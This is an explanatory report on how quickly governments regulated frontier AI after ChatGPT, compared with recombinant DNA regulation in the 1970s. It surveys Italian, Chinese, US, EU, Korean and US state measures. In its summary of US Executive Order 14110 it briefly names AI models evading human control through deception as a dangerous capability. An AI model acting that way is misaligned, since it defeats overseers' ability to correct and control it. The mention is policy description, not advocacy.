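# Why governments moved faster on frontier AI than on earlier emerging technologies

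## How to measure the speed of a government's response

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, made by a small number of companies. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of 2023, China had brought binding rules on generative AI into force, the US president had signed an executive order covering the largest models, European Union negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and the United Kingdom had hosted an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. Commentators often contrast this pace with the response to earlier technologies. In May 2023, the British magazine New Statesman (2023) counted no new UK laws on social media in nearly two decades.

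The speed of government responses is hard to compare fairly across technologies. We have to choose when each technology began and which government act counts as a response to it, and different choices can make the same government look fast or slow.

### What frontier AI is, and why the count starts with ChatGPT

Frontier AI has no generally accepted definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds several in use. Some compare a model with the most advanced ones of its day, as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit do. Others also refer to serious risks to public safety, or to the model's size and the computing power used to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its scores across many tests of general ability are at most a year behind the best available. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety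 and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold, but it includes specialised models and the software agents and robots that developers build on them.

Lawmakers have tended to prefer a numerical threshold for deciding which models to regulate. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives the two best-known ones, both measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU AI Act treats a model as a possible "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶. Both use computing power as a proxy for capability and danger, which are harder to measure. This also keeps the regulated group small, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or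 twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

The EU's AI Act uses a wider term than "frontier AI". It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Most such models are well below the frontier. The difference matters when measuring speed, because a rule about AI is not necessarily a rule about frontier AI. For example, a ban on face recognition in public places regulates AI without imposing any requirements on the companies that train frontier models.

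The usual starting date for AI is 30 November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT made the technology visible to the public. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, points out that the term "generative AI" had existed long before, but only among specialists. ChatGPT brought it to the general public and to politicians because it was free and anyone could try it. This date is a reasonable starting point if the internet and cryptocurrency are also measured from when the public could notice them. If they are measured from the first working network or the first coin, the comparison favours AI by several years.

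### Why law tends to arrive late

Scholars of technology law expect technology to change faster than the law that governs it, a tendency they call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the case in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He collected evidence of exponential growth in computing power, DNA sequencing and nanotechnology patents. He also argued that legislators often write laws as though circumstances will not change. In American air-quality law, for example, Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to one particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the environmental regulator to revise that standard periodically. Marchant also found that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over the preceding decades, so the gap would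 have widened even if invention had kept a steady pace.

Some of the delay is deliberate. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* observes that regulators normally wait until a technology has spread and settled, partly to avoid stifling it and partly because many new technologies fail before anyone needs a rule. Margan reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that has become unreasonable. This usage seems better, because a ten-year wait for a law is no great failure if hardly anyone used the technology for nine of those years.

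Waiting to regulate worked tolerably well when technologies spread slowly. The spindle, a hallmark of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, according to Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, which predates ChatGPT. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months, according to Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The pacing problem implies that AI should have been an especially hard case for governments, so a quick response to it would need explaining.

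A second idea, the Collingridge dilemma, concerns knowledge more than speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, stated it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Early in a technology's life, a government can steer it easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people, firms and investments depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

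The same article treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but they differ in one important case. If a parliament could pass a law overnight, the pacing problem would vanish, but the dilemma would remain because the parliament still would not know what to put in the law.

Collingridge's dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recasts it as a tension between knowledge and control and reviews how that tension played out over forty years. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine emits gases whose effects chemists already understand, so regulators can limit them without waiting for experience with the engine. Collingridge considered nuclear power the best example of his dilemma, but the article counts it as a success of risk management because a few technically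 competent operators run the plants and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Some cases remain hard, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI looks like one of these, although its concentration in a few companies gives governments some of the control they had over nuclear operators.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts how Collingridge tried to get around the problem. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices whose errors they could realistically correct. By that standard, an early rule is good if legislators can easily revise it. Speed alone does not make it good, because the first government to act also knows the least.

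### Three dates

A simple scheme makes the comparison more exact. It needs three dates for each technology and each government:

- T0, the day the technology or capability appears;
- T1, the day the government formally recognises it, for example in an official proposal or strategy;
- T2, the day a binding rule on it takes effect.

The response lag is the time from T0 to one of the later dates. T1 − T0 is the lag to recognition, and T2 − T0 is the lag to a binding rule. Comparisons between two technologies have to use the same lag for both, because officials can publish a strategy in weeks, while a statute may take years. A lag can be negative if a government writes about a capability before anyone releases it.

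The same government response can look fast or slow depending on the choice of T0. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, for example, took effect on 15 August 2023 (T2). The lag is 258 days, or about eight and a half months, if T0 is the release of ChatGPT, and five months if it is the release of GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023. It is roughly four years if T0 is the release of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI text generator that came out in stages during 2019.

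The choice of T0 also affects some technologies more than others. By Emborg's figures, moving the start from launch to the hundred-millionth user shortens any lag for Facebook by four and a half years, but for ChatGPT by only two months. Measuring from launch therefore makes governments look much slower on social media than measuring from mass use would. Either start is defensible, depending on whether the question is how early a government could have acted (launch) or how long it tolerated a large-scale harm (mass use).

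T1, the date when a government recognises a technology, is also hard to fix. The EU's recognition of frontier AI could be dated to 2021, well before ChatGPT, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. But Emborg notes that the draft did not define general-purpose AI and addressed only systems with a specific purpose. On a stricter reading, the EU recognised the technology later, when negotiators turned to models like ChatGPT.

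Measuring T2 requires deciding which rule counts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Three quarters of the binding instruments it found do not define general-purpose AI. When an old statute already covers a new technology, it is more informative to record the day an authority first used the statute against that technology. Otherwise, a privacy statute that already covered chatbots on the day they appeared could be given a lag of zero, though no legislator had thought about chatbots. With new statutes, the vote, the entry into force and the first day companies must comply can be years apart. T2 here means the day on which a duty binds.

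Some responses are still incomplete when the lag is measured. When New Statesman counted in May 2023, Britain's lag on social media was nearly two decades and still growing. Statisticians call such a case censored because only its minimum length is known. Leaving these cases out would make governments look faster than they are, because the average would include only completed responses.

### Speed and form

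The three dates show when a government acted but very little about what it did. A government can respond to a new technology in at least seven ways, and it can use several at once. The EU, for instance, negotiated the AI Act while the Commission was putting billions of euros into AI research.

| Form | What the government does | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Soft law | Publishes guidelines or collects pledges that carry no legal penalty | Willing companies or partner states |
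| Binding rule | Imposes a duty or a ban and punishes breaches | Power to make rules, and a definition of what they cover |
| New institution | Sets up an office to test, advise or supervise | Money and staff, plus legal powers if its orders are to bind anyone |
| Use of old powers | Applies an existing law, such as one on privacy, to the new technology | A law broad enough to fit |
| Subsidy | Pays for research, computing power or factories | A budget |
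| Export control | Stops sales of equipment or know-how to certain countries | A legal basis in trade or security law, and some hold over supply |
| Shielding law | Frees an industry from lawsuits or from other rules | A majority in the legislature |

Some forms of government response take longer than others for reasons unrelated to how seriously a government views the issue. A pledge can be ready in weeks because nobody has to enforce it. A regulator that already has a suitable statute can open a case within a day.

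They differ even more in effect, and the sharpest contrast is between a liability shield and a duty to test. The standard example of a shield is Section 230, the 1996 American provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it when the commercial web was only a few years old, so the United States was quick to legislate on the internet if judged by T2 alone. But the provision required almost nothing of the companies. It moved part of the risk from them to the people a post might harm, and an industry then grew to depend on it, which is the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma.

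A duty to test a model before release, by contrast, burdens the developer and gives the public, or at least the regulator, information that would otherwise stay inside the company. It is also much harder to write. Lawmakers have to define which models it covers, somebody has to devise tests that measure the danger, and an authority needs the skill to interpret the results and the power to act on them. The companies may resist at each point. If one country took three years to adopt a shield and another took three years to adopt a testing duty, their lags would be equal, but the second country would have done far more in that time.

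The measured speed of a government's response to AI depends on whether one counts documents or enforceable duties. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas they studied, which range from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost every body that does evaluate models lacked the power to act on its findings. Counting documents would therefore show a rapid and widespread response, while counting enforceable duties on developers would leave hardly any response to time outside the EU. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the countries with the most direct control over them.

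### The rival explanations

There are five competing explanations for why governments may have moved faster on frontier AI, and a sixth view that they did not.

- Expert warnings: prominent scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose fears of human extinction *High Anx-AI-ety* recounts in its review of 2023, convinced officials that waiting was dangerous.
- Public attention: ChatGPT made the technology visible to voters and legislators almost overnight, and, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's first AI rules* reported, EU lawmakers hurried to add language on general AI systems to a bill already near completion.
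- Company influence: AI developers asked for rules, as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did before the US Congress, and lobbied over their content, which sped up the kinds of response they could live with.
- National security and rivalry: governments came to see AI as a source of power over other states, and feared falling behind either in the technology or in setting the rules for it.
- Regret and existing law: officials who believed they had left social media too late did not want to repeat the mistake, and statutes on matters such as privacy already gave them the means to act.
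- No difference to explain: once the starting dates and the forms of response match, governments turn out to have been no faster on AI than on earlier technologies.

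## What governments did about AI after ChatGPT

Governments first responded to ChatGPT with existing powers that required no vote in a legislature. An Italian regulator, a group of Chinese agencies and the US president all acted within eleven months of its release. Statutes took much longer to apply to the companies that train frontier models. The earliest, the EU's AI Act, imposed its first duties on them thirty-two months after the release.

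| Measure | Start | Months after ChatGPT | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 4 | Binding on one company |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 8½ | Binding regulation |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 11 | Binding on agencies, with reporting duties for developers to follow |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 11 | None |
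| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 | Statute |
| China's labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | 33 | Binding regulation |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 37 | State statute |
| South Korea's framework act | 22 January 2026 | 38 | Statute |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 49 | State statute |

### Italy and China

On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority had opened an urgent investigation on its own initiative after wide media coverage of the chatbot and a breach involving users' data and conversations. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four faults the authority found: OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, it had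 no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. The order was based on the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

Less than two weeks later, the regulator set conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. Its notice of 12 April, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), gave OpenAI until 30 April to publish a clear explanation of how it used personal data and to ask Italian users their age. The company also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data for training. It could no longer justify that training as part of its contract with users, and had to rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest". OpenAI had until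 September to introduce a fuller system for verifying ages.

ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The legal case continued and led to a €15 million fine, which the Court of Rome annulled in March 2026.

Italy's order was the fastest binding act of the period, and it changed how OpenAI treated its users. But its conditions dealt with personal data and children's access, not with what the model could do or whether OpenAI had tested it for dangerous abilities.

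China was the first country to introduce binding rules written for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023. Ninety days later, it and six other agencies issued the final version, which took effect on 15 August. Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* describes the rules as the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. Five days before ChatGPT came out, the regulator had already issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covered AI-made images, voices and text.

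The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Providers must take effective steps to improve their training data, sign service agreements with registered users and deal promptly with illegal content. They must also keep output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

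The agencies relaxed the rules between April and July. TAG Alliances' *China's New Measures on Generative AI Services* (2023) describes the final text as softer and friendlier to business than the draft. The draft would have given providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final Interim Measures dropped that deadline. They also exempted organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so they did not cover a Chinese laboratory training a model of any size for its own use.

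### The US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set reporting requirements for AI models based on the computing power used to train them. These requirements began to apply before the public could use a model.

The order covered much of government, but its main provisions for frontier AI are in section 4 (Federal Register, 2023). They concern "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards to the version it sold.

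Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to do so. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Each company had to report on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them from attack;
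- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until officials worked out better criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report their clusters' location and capacity if the machines had fast connections between them and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Officials could therefore learn of a frontier training run from either the developer or the owner of the machines.

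Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer rented computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing.

These provisions gave the government information, which is one of the harder things to obtain early in a technology's life, but little power to act on it. A company that reported alarming test results could still release the model, because the reporting section required no licence and set no standard for models to meet. The order was also easy to undo, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

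### The Bletchley Declaration and the first safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, delegations met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit, which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called that June. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including both the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

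The declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

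The Bletchley commitments are modest. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. They did not require governments to pass laws or companies to submit models for testing. In measuring the response lag, Bletchley is a very clear case of recognition (T1) but does not change the date of a binding rule (T2). Still, it is unusual for so many governments, including rivals, to recognise a possible catastrophe from a technology before one has occurred.

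On the summit's second day, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, which made a government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. That team had taken four months to build, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presents the institute as the first state-backed body to work on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. The government wanted it "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

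The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit and placed it under NIST. The US Department of Commerce (2023) tasked it with developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and with providing places where researchers could evaluate new risks. Other countries followed with their own institutes. IAPP's *Tracking evolving policy paradigms in a hallmark year for AI governance* reports that by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, there were enough institutes for governments to agree that they should cooperate with one another.

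The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading systems before their public release and works with the companies to make them safer. The companies take part voluntarily, because no British statute obliges a developer to hand over a model. This arrangement gave officials technical expertise years before any parliament could have passed a law requiring tests, but it depends on the companies continuing to cooperate.

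### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, in a draft that had no obvious place for a general-purpose chatbot. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. The position mentioned general-purpose AI but left the specific requirements for the Commission to settle later.

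The European Parliament had more time than the Council of the EU to react to ChatGPT. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 added duties for providers of "foundation models", the large models on which developers build other products. Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single text. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the models themselves that autumn, but negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December 2023, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release.

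The result was a new chapter on general-purpose AI models, Articles 51 to 56 of the Act, with two levels of duty. Every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

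Providers of free and open-source models are largely exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". In that case, the provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

A model above the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is legally presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be just as capable, based on factors such as test results or number of users. It may change the threshold as the technology advances, without reopening the Act. Legislators thus built in some of the flexibility that Collingridge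 recommended, but much more for deciding which models pose a systemic risk than for the duties themselves.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so it covers smaller models. The Act also requires companies to take safety measures, whereas the US order only required them to report any they had taken. Providers that break the Act's rules on models face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

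The Act took effect slowly. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and bans on certain uses, including some forms of predictive policing, applied from 2 February 2025. In July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety, which companies could follow to show that they complied with the Act. The duties on models began on 2 August 2025, as the timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows. The Commission's power to fine model providers was set to begin a year later, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

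EU legislators took about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for a kind of model that their original bill had barely considered. That is quick for an institution that must reconcile 27 governments and a parliament. But developers had no duties under these rules until 32 months after the release, and could not be fined until 44 months after it.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

South Korea's National Assembly passed a framework act on AI in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of it is about promoting the industry. Stanford HAI describes it as the main statutory basis for the government's AI strategy and support measures, and for standards and safeguards. Companies must tell users when they are using generative AI and must manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, such as those in medicine. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must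 assess and reduce safety risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. That fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of this size, so the act's influence on frontier developers will depend mostly on their wish to stay on good terms with the Korean authorities.

China continued to regulate particular uses of AI. Its agencies finalised labelling rules in March 2025, which took effect that September. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a noticeable label, and the file must contain a hidden one. Rules followed in 2026 for companion AI, chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind people after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine,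 and to have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. Like the Interim Measures, these rules apply to services offered to the public, however capable the underlying model is.

In the United States, the Trump administration withdrew most of the earlier federal safety rules, and states became the main regulators of frontier developers, according to Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026). California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order that Trump rescinded in January 2025.

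Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also notify the state's emergency office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not specify how safe a model must be, so a developer can comply with much of the law by writing down its own precautions and following them.

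New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but they must report an incident within 72 hours. Fines can reach one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. The act also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The act's requirements take effect on 1 January 2027.

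Illinois has added a law that requires audits. Under disclosure laws, the public has to rely largely on a company's description of its own conduct. An auditor can check that description against what the company does.

Federal measures in 2026 were mostly voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, developers may give the government 30 days to examine an advanced model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order, which focuses on cybersecurity, does not require licensing and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also reports that the administration took the much more forceful step of requiring Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. As in Italy three years earlier,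 the executive branch could stop a specific product long before the legislature had a general rule.

Governments also kept issuing new declarations. In September 2026, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The same month, Trump announced an accord on superintelligence with executives from six leading AI developers. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, describes the accord as voluntary and non-binding in its *Policy Tracker*.

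### How many AI laws there are

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) treats the spread of generative AI at the end of 2022 as a turning point, after which governments sped up their efforts to regulate and shifted their focus from soft law to hard law. Counts of AI measures show a steep rise, but they differ greatly in what they include.

The largest count comes from Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of government measures on the digital economy. By November 2026 it had recorded 1,756 developments in AI policy since 2020, and activity had grown fifteenfold in four years. Governments had adopted or brought into force 759 of these developments and were still deliberating on 821.

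Even some of the completed ones are not rules for AI developers. For instance, Digital Policy Alert's entry on the Italian case lists six dated steps and marks three "in force": the fine, the return of ChatGPT to Italy, and the court's annulment of the fine. The label means that an official decision has taken effect, even if the decision frees a company from a penalty. The total is therefore a good measure of how busy governments have been with AI, but not of how many duties they have imposed.

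Stanford HAI counts only AI-related bills that became national law in G20 countries. The United States passed 25 between 2016 and 2025, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. Most other members passed six or fewer. The whole group passed 11 in 2025. By this count, national legislatures have passed far fewer AI laws than the number of announcements would suggest.

But China has only one law in the stricter count, the same as Argentina, Canada and India, probably because the dataset covers legislation and China's main AI rules came from government agencies. A government that regulates quickly by decree looks almost inactive in such a count. The United States ranks first with 25 laws, although it has no federal statute that imposes general safety duties on frontier developers. One of the 25 is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images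 published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a report.

In the first year after ChatGPT, Congress turned its attention to AI about as fast as anyone could have expected, but it passed little legislation on it. The number of witnesses at its AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

State legislatures have been more productive. They passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, including 20 in California, up from fewer than ten in 2020. The tally counts every law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it misses some relevant laws and counts others that have little to do with frontier models. The 2025 laws include Utah's law on mental health chatbots and Montana's Right to Compute Act, which mainly protects people from regulation by limiting the government's power to restrict the use of computers and AI.

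The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) assesses the same legislatures less favorably, finding that they have introduced many AI bills but that the enacted laws remain limited in number and reach. It says much of the attention has gone to consumer privacy and to particular industries such as healthcare and journalism. The assessments differ partly in their standards, since 150 laws is a large number for one year but few of them govern the training or release of a frontier model. The total also gives SB 53 and the Montana law equal weight.

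## How governments responded to genetic engineering

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies the foreign genes each time it divides and may make the proteins they encode.

American scientists found an easy way to do genetic engineering in 1973. By June 1976 the US government had detailed safety rules for it, although no company had yet sold a genetically engineered product and no accident had hurt anyone. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response "remarkably swift". Genetic engineering poses the most serious problem of any earlier technology for the claim that governments were uniquely fast on AI.

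### The pause of 1974

Biologists began to worry about genetic engineering before it worked. The historian Doogab Yi (2025) traces the first alarm to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, who in December 1970 started work on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz planned to put some of the virus's DNA into bacteria.

The fullest account of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so this is an insider's history. Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Mertz meant to use *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that it could carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg postponed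 that part of the work. In January 1973, about 100 scientists discussed the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

Meanwhile the experiments had become much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it can join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, of Stanford, used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic. The hybrid made *E. coli* resistant to both. Boyer described the result at a conference in June 1973, where the biologists attending voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. They also published their request.

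The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories, who included Cohen, also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

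The pause had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 150 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries, and NIH paid most of the cost.

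The scientists didn't agree on much at first. A panel on plasmids proposed such elaborate restrictions that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the pause without those restrictions. Biologists also suspected that strangers from other specialities would restrict their work unfairly. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped them move towards agreement by promoting "biological containment", the use of bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory and would do little harm if they escaped.

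On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could face lawsuits over accidents, and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson recalls that the warnings strengthened their resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. It sets out four levels of containment.

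| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are measurable and probably slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism that is unlikely to spread differently or cause more disease | No sucking of liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a mist |
| Moderate | Could well produce an agent able to cause significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
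| High | Could produce an organism that does severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, weakened organisms that have passed rigorous tests |

The statement advised against some experiments as too dangerous even for the highest containment level. These included using DNA from the most dangerous microbes, using genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

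The scientists expected some of their estimates to be wrong. They called the risk levels interim, said protection should be greatest at the beginning, and asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in nature.

### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference closed, and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fredrickson issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH acknowledged in the notice accompanying its *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

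The guidelines kept the four levels of physical containment and combined them with biological containment, so each experiment required both a suitable laboratory and a suitable organism. They also banned some work, including the release of any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to check its own laboratories, since NIH could not inspect every laboratory in the country.

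NIH enforced the rules through its grants, so a scientist who broke the rules could lose the laboratory's funding. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation partly because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them quickly. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest in regulating research it paid for.

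The NIH guidelines did not formally bind companies that took no NIH money. According to the agency's press release (NIH, 1976), the guidelines "govern" its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, but other laboratories are only "expected" to adopt them. The National Library of Medicine reports that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply. Those powers must have seemed insufficient at the time, because in March 1977 a federal committee looking for ways to extend the guidelines to private firms recommended new legislation.

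### Cambridge and Congress

On the evening Fredrickson released the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should be allowed to do the research at all. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser describe this in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025).

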